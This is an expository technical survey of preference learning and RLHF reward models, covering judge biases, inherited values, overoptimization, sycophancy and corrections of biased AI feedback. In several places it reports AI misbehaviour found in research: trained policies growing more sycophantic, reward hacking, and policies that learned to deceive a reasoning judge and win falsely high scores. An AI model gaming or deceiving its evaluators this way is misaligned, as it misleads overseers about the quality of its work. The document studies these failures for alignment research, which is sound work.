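A learner that correctly models how someone chooses can still infer the wrong reward if it is mistaken about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

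In the worst case, the learner infers the opposite of the demonstrator's actual preferences. One simulated demonstrator had only two routes to choose from, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed a different set of alternatives, all shorter and with less lava than the chosen route, so it inferred that the demonstrator preferred long routes and lava.

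This can happen only if the demonstrator lacks the best option and the learner's assumed set of options omits some that the demonstrator had. In 24 simulations of such cases, the policy lost an average of 2.06 units of reward from the mistake. When the demonstrator lacked the best option but the learner's set included all of the demonstrator's options, the average loss was 0.23. The typical loss was zero in both cases, and a few very large losses, the highest 24.7, account for most of the difference. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many alternatives rather than too few.

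These results also come from demonstrations. Freedman and colleagues point out that in a comparison the alternatives are just the two items shown, so the learner normally knows them. The problem returns if a developer discards the losing answers and trains a model to imitate the winners, because the better of two terrible answers then looks like the best answer anyone could have written. It also returns if a program shortens long answers to fit the judge's input limit but trains the reward model on the full text, because the judge compared only the shortened versions.

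### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong assumptions still lead to the right behaviour, given unlimited demonstrations. The answer depends on the model the learner uses:

| Learner's assumption | Mistakes that leave the best policies unchanged | Mistakes that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged |
|---|---|---|
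| The person always acts optimally | None | No guarantee even without mistakes |
| Better actions are exponentially more likely (Boltzmann rationality) | Any, as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong value for how random the person is |

The Boltzmann model is the equivalent of the Bradley-Terry model for choices among many actions. Neither model guarantees the right policies if the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions change the world, although the middle column makes the Boltzmann model appear very tolerant of error.

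Skalse and Abate expected small mistakes of this sort to have small effects, but left the question open. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows that if the environment changes at all after the demonstrations, some reward functions that fitted those demonstrations equally well will disagree about the new environment as much as two reward functions can. It also shows that none of the standard models is robust to small, arbitrary departures in behaviour. Hong and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem, but they assume log-concavity and a uniquely identifiable reward, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward function.

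The forgiving result for Boltzmann rationality does not extend to comparisons. The natural equivalent would be that the Bradley-Terry model ranks an answer first whenever it wins most of its comparisons with each rival. The earlier example with two conflicting rankings is a counterexample. A beat each rival 60% of the time, but the fit put B first because B beat C every time. The results differ because a Boltzmann model can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability, so the fitted reward is always highest for the actions the demonstrator chooses most often. The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce every pattern of choices among three answers, and its best fit may rank an answer below one it usually beats.

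Assuming the wrong level of randomness in the judge still changes only the scale of the learned reward. If a judge is twice as decisive as the developer assumes, every gap between learned rewards doubles and the ranking stays the same. This is harmless when a program only picks the highest-scoring answer. But when the developer trains with a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the penalty's weight, so the policy moves further from its starting point than the developer intended.

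### Biases of AI judges

The damage from a judge's bias depends largely on whether the bias concerns the answer itself or the prompt that the judge reads. If a judge prefers longer answers, that preference becomes part of the learned reward, because length is a property of the answer. A preference for answers in a certain position is easier to counter, because a program can shuffle their order in the prompt.

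Suppose a judge adds 2 to the score of whichever answer comes first, and the better answer's score is otherwise 1 higher. The judge picks the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. If the program chooses the order at random, the better answer wins 61% of the time, and the learned gap is 0.45 instead of 1. Like random flips, this bias shrinks the gap but keeps its sign. If the program instead always puts the newest policy's answer first, that policy's answers always get the extra 2, and the reward model learns a bonus for sounding like the newest policy.

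Judges may also favour their own answers or those from related models. If both answers in every pair come from the same policy, a flat bonus for that policy cancels, as does a constant added to every answer to one prompt. But many datasets pool answers from several models, so the bonus does not always cancel. A judge that gave its own model family a bonus of 1 would pick that family's answer 73% of the time over an equally good answer from an unrelated model. The reward model would then learn to reward whatever distinguishes that family's writing. This bias is hard to measure because models related to a strong judge are often strong too, and some of their extra wins reflect better answers.

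A judge can have a less obvious connection to a model it evaluates, through that model's training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied judges related to the model that wrote this data. The two could be the same model, one could descend from the other, or they could belong to the same family. The researchers trained small student models on answers from different large models, then had the large models compare the students' answers. The judges tended to favour their own students, even though they were poor at recognizing the students' writing.

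The experiment showed that an evaluation can overrate a student model when the judge is related to the student's teacher. The same bias would affect preference labels whenever the student's answers are compared with answers from unrelated models. This is a realistic risk. In the recipes that Sharma and colleagues examined, for example, a model first imitated answers written by GPT-3.5, and then GPT-4, which is from the same family, acted as the judge for the next stage of training.

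### Traits that pass between related models

Reading the data may not catch such problems, because some traits seem to pass between models without leaving anything for a person to notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained. After being trained to imitate these lists, a second copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

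The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, which suggests that the lists did not contain a message about owls that every reader could decode. The researchers proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a teacher and a student start from the same parameters and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small step towards imitating the teacher on *any* material moves the student towards the teacher overall, or at least not away from it.

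This evidence comes from imitation, in which a student learns from every number in a list, whereas a preference label records only which of two texts won. The risk is probably greatest for constructed preferences, where the favoured model writes every winning answer and training raises the probability of those answers relative to the losing ones. It is presumably lower when a judge only picks between answers that another model wrote, though a trait could still be passed on if it influences the judge's choices. Filtering out suspicious text wouldn't help much in either case. Using a judge or teacher from a different model family should help more, because the transfer depends on a shared starting point.

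### Values that come from the reward model's own base

The reward model can introduce errors even if the labels are perfect. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and train it further on preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the values of this base model persist in the finished reward model.

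The researchers asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, they had compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

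The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. It used words that psychologists had sorted into agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships ("friends", "family"). Reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those based on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as would be expected if the models differ in values and not just in how often they use certain words.

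The difference was already present in the base models. Christian and colleagues scored each word by the logarithm of the ratio of Llama's probability for it to Gemma's, adjusted to ignore words that neither model would use. They treated this score as a reward, and its formula is nearly the same as that of the hidden reward behind labels from two fixed sources. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings across the two families, with models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A developer who marked Llama's answers as winners over Gemma's would therefore teach a preference for freedom over love, among other things.

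To hold the labels fixed, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. When the researchers varied the amount of data, more pairs generally led to a smaller gap, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. But a reward model based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also still differed strikingly, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved parts of the base model.

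These experiments used one-word answers to unusual questions, and preference datasets probably contain few pairs that compare love with freedom. Such pairs have almost no weight in the formula from Pukdee and colleagues, so their order after fitting depends largely on how the network ranked them beforehand. More labels for such pairs can correct this inherited bias, whereas more labels from a judge that prefers longer answers only reinforce the judge's bias.

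The values a reward model inherits could be harder to correct if the judge comes from the same family, because the judge's labels might reflect the same values. A developer can look for inherited values by training reward models from two different families on the same labels and examining the answers they disagree on. This comparison would not reveal values that both families share.

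## What happens when a policy is trained on the mistaken reward

A reward model's mistakes, such as a bonus for length learned from a biased judge, affect users only when a developer trains a policy on the learned reward. The damage depends on how often the policy wrote overrated answers before that training and how strongly the training favours high scores.

### How training changes the odds

The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, came up earlier in words. As a formula, it is

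$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a short proof, which begins with the same rearrangement as DPO:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

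$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

When we compare two answers, $Z$ cancels. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, writes the result as a ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

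The true reward doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a good answer has a true reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 99%. A bad answer has a true reward of 0 and starts at 1%, but a spurious bonus raises its learned reward to 1.5. The learned gap is 0.5 in favour of the bad answer, so training multiplies its odds by $e^{0.5/\beta}$:

| Penalty weight | Bad answer's odds multiplied by | Bad answer's share | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
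|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 1% | 1.005 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 1.008 | 0.984 |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 1.035 | 0.931 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% | 1.300 | 0.400 |

A developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady improvement.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, has the same problem without any training. It returns the bad answer whenever any of the $n$ draws is bad, which happens 15% of the time with 16 draws and 63% with 100.

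### Why an accuracy test can miss the problem

"Good" and "bad" could also be two kinds of answer, each with many slightly different examples that the reward model ranks correctly among themselves. If a developer draws pairs from the starting policy, only 2% of them contain one answer of each kind. The reward model gets those pairs wrong and the other 98% right. People often disagree on a quarter of such pairs, so a 2% error rate would give the developer little reason to worry.

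Training with a penalty weight of 0.1 makes the rare mistake common. Afterwards, 48% of pairs contain one answer of each kind, and the same reward model judges only 52% of pairs correctly. A test on the starting policy's answers, however large, can't rule out such an increase unless the developer looks specifically at the pairs the reward model gets wrong.

### When the spurious part of the reward wins

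A bonus for something irrelevant doesn't always lower quality. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works out when it does by splitting the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality, $s$ is a feature that the labels reward even though it doesn't make answers better, and $\alpha$ is the weight on quality. The example above has this form with $\alpha = 0.4$ if we multiply its rewards and penalty weight by 0.4.

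When $\alpha$ is 1, the learned reward is simply quality. Gans proves that training then never lowers the average of any measure that increases with quality, whatever the penalty weight. When $\alpha$ is below 1, training multiplies the share of answers at each quality level by

$$e^{\alpha q/\beta} \times \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta} \mid q\big]$$

and then rescales the shares to add up to one. The first factor favours better answers. The second is the average boost that answers of that quality get from the spurious feature. If the feature is equally common at every level of quality, the second factor is the same throughout and cancels. Training then spends some of its KL budget on the feature, but quality still rises.

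Quality can fall only if worse answers tend to get a larger boost. In the example, only the bad answer has the feature, and its boost outweighs the good answer's advantage in quality at every penalty weight. Preference data may not reveal this, because longer answers, for example, might be better on average in the data but worse among the answers a trained policy writes. Gans gives an example in which the learned reward appears to predict quality in the training data, yet training on it lowers the share of acceptable answers.

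A learned reward can also include the right qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but weigh them wrongly. Gans shows that as the penalty weight falls, the policy concentrates on the answers that score best under the weights given to those qualities in training. If users need different weights, a system that could still choose among all the starting policy's answers would serve them better.

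### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

The same reasoning explains how a model can become more sycophantic. One test question asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and the user adds that they think it can. An answer can agree with this mistake or correct it. Let $A$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the probability of agreement by exactly

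$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common if and only if $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher on average among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. With a strong penalty, it is usually enough to compare the two groups' average rewards.

With a weaker penalty, a few exceptional scores can decide the outcome. Suppose the starting policy agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user otherwise. Every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Correcting answers have the higher average score, 1 compared with 0.5, and training with a penalty weight of 5 lowers agreement slightly, to 49%. At a penalty weight of 1, the answers that score 5 make up most of the output, and agreement rises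 to 85%. A developer who had tried only the higher penalty weight would have expected a lower one to reduce agreement further.

Shapira and colleagues add that the effect nearly disappears if the starting policy hardly ever agrees with the mistake. This is true of gentle training, but a low starting rate isn't reliable protection, since the bad answer in the first example also started at 1% and ended at 60%.

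If unlimited labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that a labeller picks the agreeing one. The learned reward favours agreement on average when this number is positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because a few that almost always lose can pull the average down.

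Even this rule can fail if the labels don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing and two correcting answers, which form four mixed pairs. The agreeing answer wins 98% of the time in one pair, but the correcting answer wins more often in the other three. The average log-odds still favour agreement by 0.32, entirely because of the first pair. No Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce all these probabilities. The best fit predicts only 58% for the first pair, and it gives agreeing answers an average reward 0.07 lower than correcting ones.

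In this case the poor fit happens to help, because gentle training would reduce sycophancy despite the biased labels. But if the two groups' names are swapped, labels that favour correction on average produce a reward that favours agreement. AI judges' labels often fit no single reward, so a developer can't safely infer the direction of training from the average label. The direction is guaranteed only when the bias is large compared with the fit's errors on such pairs.

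Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in practice. They wrote 128 answers to each of several thousand factual questions, half following instructions to agree with the user and half following instructions to correct the user. They scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons. For 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The two sets of answers also differed in style, so some of the gap may come from higher scores for an encouraging tone.

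The gap predicted what happened under optimization. The researchers applied best-of-$n$ sampling to a separate model. As $n$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

These reward models learned from people, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on explicit rules might avoid the bias. Machine labels don't guarantee that they will avoid it, though, since sycophantic agreement rose in Olmo 3.

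They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts just enough from the reward of every agreeing answer to make the two averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ equal. In the first example, subtracting 0.5 from the bad answer's learned reward would keep that answer's probability at 1%. The correction requires a program that detects agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

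### Experiments with a machine as the gold standard

In a real project nobody can look up the true reward, and asking people to rate the policy throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always picking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized policies against those models, and then scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

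The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, but in both, $a$ governs the early gains and $b$ governs how quickly they run out. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores started falling later. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than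 chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which a high learned score is a weaker sign of a high gold score. If the learned reward differed from the gold reward only by independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the learned one but would never drop.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences instead of a gold score.

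Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of labels, $M$. Their theory treats optimization as picking the best of many draws from a bell curve. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, the labels can't support a larger gain than picking the best of that many draws. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the gain separately. Together these give

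$$\text{best achievable gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Under this rule, collecting 500 times as many labels raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The rule also suggests letting the policy move further from its starting point as labels accumulate, with $K$ growing like $\log M$.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no random errors, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and calculated the reweighted policy directly, without training a policy.

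In all these experiments, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. The experiments are therefore good for studying how a policy exploits differences between a reward model and its labeller, but they can't show how the labeller differs from people, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. If the gold model had given the bad answer in the first example the same bonus of 1.5, the gold score would have risen from 1.005 to 1.300 while the true reward fell from 0.99 to 0.40. The gold curve would have shown no decline, much as in AlpacaFarm's first simulation with GPT-4.

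Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more troubling case. They trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores of a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. When the smaller judges answered immediately, the gold scores of the policies trained with them rose and then fell, as usual, but policies trained with judges that reasoned first reached high gold scores and seemed to be a clear success.

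The researchers read the answers and found that these policies had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of helping the user, even though the judge's prompt already included instructions meant to prevent this. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, one 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

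Raychev and colleagues had found the opposite, that immediate judges usually trained better policies, but their reference judge was also immediate. The gold judge here was a reasoning judge, and the successful small judges had learned from its reasoning. In both studies, the policies that scored best were trained by judges similar to the one that gave the final scores.

### Whether a strong enough penalty solves the problem

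A stronger KL penalty limits the harm from a mistaken reward, but it holds back good changes just as much as bad ones. Gans recommends a larger penalty when the reward may be wrong. At a penalty weight of 1, the bad answer in the first example rises only from 1% to 1.6%. If that rare answer had really been better by 0.5, its share would also have risen to only 1.6%, and reaching 60% would have required the same weak penalty of 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn.

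Even the strongest penalty also can't push the bad answer below its original 1%, because that answer's learned reward is still higher. With the correct reward and a penalty weight of 1, training would have cut the 1% to 0.4%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reasonably calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the reward.

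The penalty works well under some conditions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is independent of utility, both are light-tailed (very high values are exponentially rare), and utility has no upper limit, gradually weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

If the error is heavy-tailed, extreme scores are less rare, and keeping the KL divergence small does not give that assurance. For example, the reward model might overrate by 10,000 an answer that the starting policy writes once in a million times. If training raises that rate to once in a thousand, the average learned reward rises by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. The policy then scores much higher on the learned reward, but 99.9% of its answers are only as good as before.

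Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text that one of the models overrated, the results were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised reward by only a few hundredths of a point. This is reassuring about extreme scores, but they also think that real errors are probably not independent of utility. Such errors can do harm even when they are modest, as in the first example, where the only error is a bonus of 1.5 that goes to the worse answer.

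The chi-squared penalty used in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) can help with heavy tails. It depends on squared changes in probability relative to the starting probability. In the one-in-a-million case, it would be about 1 instead of 0.006. But it still measures only how far the probabilities have moved, so it can't distinguish a rare good answer from a rare bad one.

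The experiments only modestly support using a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it didn't improve their results. Some large-scale training of reasoning models also omits it, but at least one such project used rule-based rewards, so this isn't good evidence that a policy can safely do without a penalty when its reward comes from an AI judge's labels.

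The alternative is to repair the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each score from a small number of non-negative factors to stop the reward model from relying on shortcuts such as length and style. They report that this substantially reduces over-optimization. The method should help most when the reward model has picked up a shortcut that the labels only weakly support. If the bias comes from the judge itself, the reward model needs another source of information about what people value.

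## Correcting machine preferences with human ones

A small number of human labels can show how far a judge's labels are from people's. Suppose an AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a new policy and one from an old policy, and favours the new policy in 70% of them. People label 200 of these pairs, drawn at random, and favour the new policy in 55%. The judge favours it in 70% of the same 200 pairs. Subtracting the 15-percentage-point difference from the judge's result on the full set gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

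Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs, so another million labels from the judge would hardly reduce it. The judge's 70% has a standard error of about half a point. If the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the 15-point bias has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 62%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that corrections of this kind give valid confidence intervals however poor the machine's predictions are. But the machine labels may not replace many human ones. In the example, the 200 human labels alone would also have given 55%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 10,000 machine labels added only as much precision as about 14 more human labels would have. With a worse judge, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone.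 *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the predictions. In the example, giving the judge's labels a little over half their usual weight would make them add as much precision as about 66 more human labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings they measured in practice were even smaller. The judge in the example is also fairly good by current standards. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of 39,716 human choices between chatbots' answers.

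### Subtracting the bias from the training loss

Training is harder than measuring a win rate, because the judge's bias can differ from one kind of pair to another. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference labels. The method starts with many machine-labelled pairs and a few human-labelled ones, which may come from a different source, such as a public dataset.

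1. The judge labels the human-labelled pairs too, so each of these pairs has two labels.
2. A program gives each of these pairs a weight. The weight is higher if the pair resembles the machine-labelled data, and lower if it is typical only of the human-labelled data.
3. The program computes the DPO loss on each of these pairs twice, once with the judge's label and once with the person's. The weighted average of the differences is the estimated bias.
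4. The program subtracts this bias from the average loss on the machine-labelled pairs and trains the policy on the result.

With $N$ machine-labelled pairs and $n$ human-labelled ones, the corrected loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\text{judge}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{judge}) - \ell_i(\text{human})\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair and $w_i$ is the weight. If the judge and the person agree on a pair, the difference is zero and the pair drops out. If they disagree, the correction pushes the policy away from the judge's choice.

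The judge from earlier, which gave longer answers a 1.5-point bonus, picked a longer but worse answer 35 percentage points too often. Over many such pairs, the correction removes this excess, so the loss is smallest when the reward model scores the longer answer 1 point lower instead of 0.5 points higher. This works even if the developer doesn't know that length was the problem.

The weight in step 2 is the probability that the machine-labelled source would produce these two answers, divided by the probability that the human-labelled source would. These probabilities are often unknown, so Xia and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. With equal numbers of pairs from each source, a pair that the classifier considers three times as likely to be machine-labelled as human-labelled gets a weight of 3.

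The method assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under this and some technical conditions, Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's reward differs from that of the best policy, trained with the same KL penalty, by at most a constant times

$$\Big(\frac{v}{N}\Big)^{1/4} + \Big(\frac{v\,\nu}{n}\Big)^{1/4} + \sqrt{\nu}\times(\text{error in the weights})$$

Here $v$ measures how complex the policy is and $\nu$ is how often the judge disagrees with people. Halving the disagreement rate shrinks the middle term as much as doubling the number of human labels. Halving the term itself takes 16 times as many human labels, or four times as many under stricter conditions.

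### Correcting a win rate during training

Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), doesn't need a Bradley-Terry reward. It maximizes the probability that people prefer the new policy's answer to the starting policy's, minus a KL penalty. This probability is well defined even if people's preferences form a cycle.

At each training step, both policies answer a new batch of prompts, and the judge compares the answers. The program then weights the human-labelled pairs to resemble comparisons between these two policies, uses them to estimate the judge's bias, and subtracts that bias from the judge's result. This repeats the 70-minus-15 calculation as the policy changes.

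The estimated win rate has a lasting bias only if the judge and the weights are both wrong, because the bias depends on the product of their errors. A biased judge therefore causes no lasting bias in the estimate when the weights are exact. Xia and colleagues also prove that a version using the judge's probabilities eventually measures a fixed policy's win rate as precisely as the data allow. But this result requires the judge's probabilities to approach people's as the data grow, so it doesn't cover a judge that stays biased. It also applies only to measuring a policy, not to training one.

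### Results with machine and human labels

Xia and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks, adding a different bias to each judge. By default, a fifth of the data had "target" labels, which represented the correct preferences, and the biased judge labelled the rest. The table shows win rates for policies trained with DPO, measured against the starting policy for film reviews and against texts from the dataset for the other two tasks.

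| Task | Bias added to the judge | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | Target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Favours the first answer listed | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Favours longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Favours text it would write itself | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between mixed labels and target labels. It also helped on summaries when only 5% of the data had target labels.

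DIPO improved on its uncorrected baseline by 2 to 4 points. On summaries, however, a GPT-6 judge not used in training rated it slightly below the baseline. A variant with an extra term based only on target labels did better on every task, raising the summary win rate from 70% to 76%. Some of that gain may come from a looser constraint on training, since Xia and colleagues note that the extra term halves the effective KL penalty.

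A sentiment classifier supplied the target labels for film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other tasks, so none came from people. The same models scored the finished policies. The experiments therefore show that the correction can move a policy from one machine's preferences towards another's. Each score comes from a single training run, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.

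Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, used real human labels to test a similar correction for image generators. They kept the human labels for 1,250 of 5,000 image pairs and had a vision-language model label the rest. The model's labels matched people's on about 83% of pairs, but it gave more weight to consistent style and less to photorealism than people did.

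Their method is equivalent to changing the labels on the pairs that people checked. It starts from the judge's label and moves it towards the person's by the difference between the two, multiplied by the total number of pairs divided by the number checked. Here that factor is four, so if the judge's label is 0 and the person's is 1, the policy trains on a label of 4. Going past the person's label makes up for similar mistakes on the three-quarters of pairs that nobody checked. In practice, Pham and colleagues used equal numbers of checked and unchecked pairs in each training batch, which reduced the factor to two.

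Human raters preferred the corrected model's images to those of a model trained on the uncorrected mixture 54% of the time, ignoring ties, and 57% of the time on visual quality. But they preferred a model trained on all 5,000 human labels to the corrected one 54% of the time. These differences are modest, but they reflect human preferences directly. Replacing the judge with one that was right only half the time gave similar results on an automatic measure. The correction evidently protects against a bad judge, but the result also suggests that a good judge added little.

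### When the correction can fail

The correction treats any departure from the human labels as bias, so it reproduces the labellers' mistakes. Whether the labels should have this role is the question of authority and evidence discussed earlier. The labellers may also be unrepresentative. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses this by combining human ratings with ratings from a language model told to answer as people from particular backgrounds. The combined estimate is valid if either the prediction of human ratings or the reweighting of the sample is good enough.

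The two sets of labels must also use the same mix of prompts. Xia and colleagues' weights adjust for differences in the answers, but not for differences in the distribution of prompts. If a judge favours long answers by 15 points on summaries and not at all on arithmetic, subtracting the bias measured on summaries would introduce an error into the arithmetic labels.

A developer shouldn't train the judge on the human labels used to check it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the judge's errors would then look smaller than they are. Pham and colleagues saw a likely example of this when the correction helped much less with the image model labelling pairs for its own training than with an outside judge.

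The most serious difficulty is that the human-labelled pairs must include the kinds of answers the new policy writes. In an earlier example, training raised a bad answer's probability from 1% to 60%. Suppose people had labelled 200 pairs from the starting policy, and the program uses one answer from each pair to represent the new policy. About two of those answers would be bad. To match the new policy, each bad answer would need a weight of 60 and each of the others a weight of 0.4, so two labels would carry 60% of the total weight. There is also a 13% chance that the sample would contain no bad answers, and then no weighting could show how the judge treats them.

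Long answers make this worse because small changes multiply. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If training makes each of an answer's 300 tokens just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20 times as likely.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that under fairly general conditions such reweighting needs about $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the one that produced the samples. A divergence of 5 requires about 150 samples, and a divergence of 10 about 22,000. A few hundred human labels are therefore enough for the correction only while the policy's answers stay close to the ones people judged.

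Xia and colleagues keep DIPO's weights between 0.8 and 1.25, which prevents a few labels from dominating. But an answer that has become 60 times as common then counts as only 1.25 times as common, so the correction mostly reflects the judge's bias on the old answers. Their proofs don't cover this version because they assume unlimited weights. Allowing a slightly wider range lowered the win rates by one or two points.

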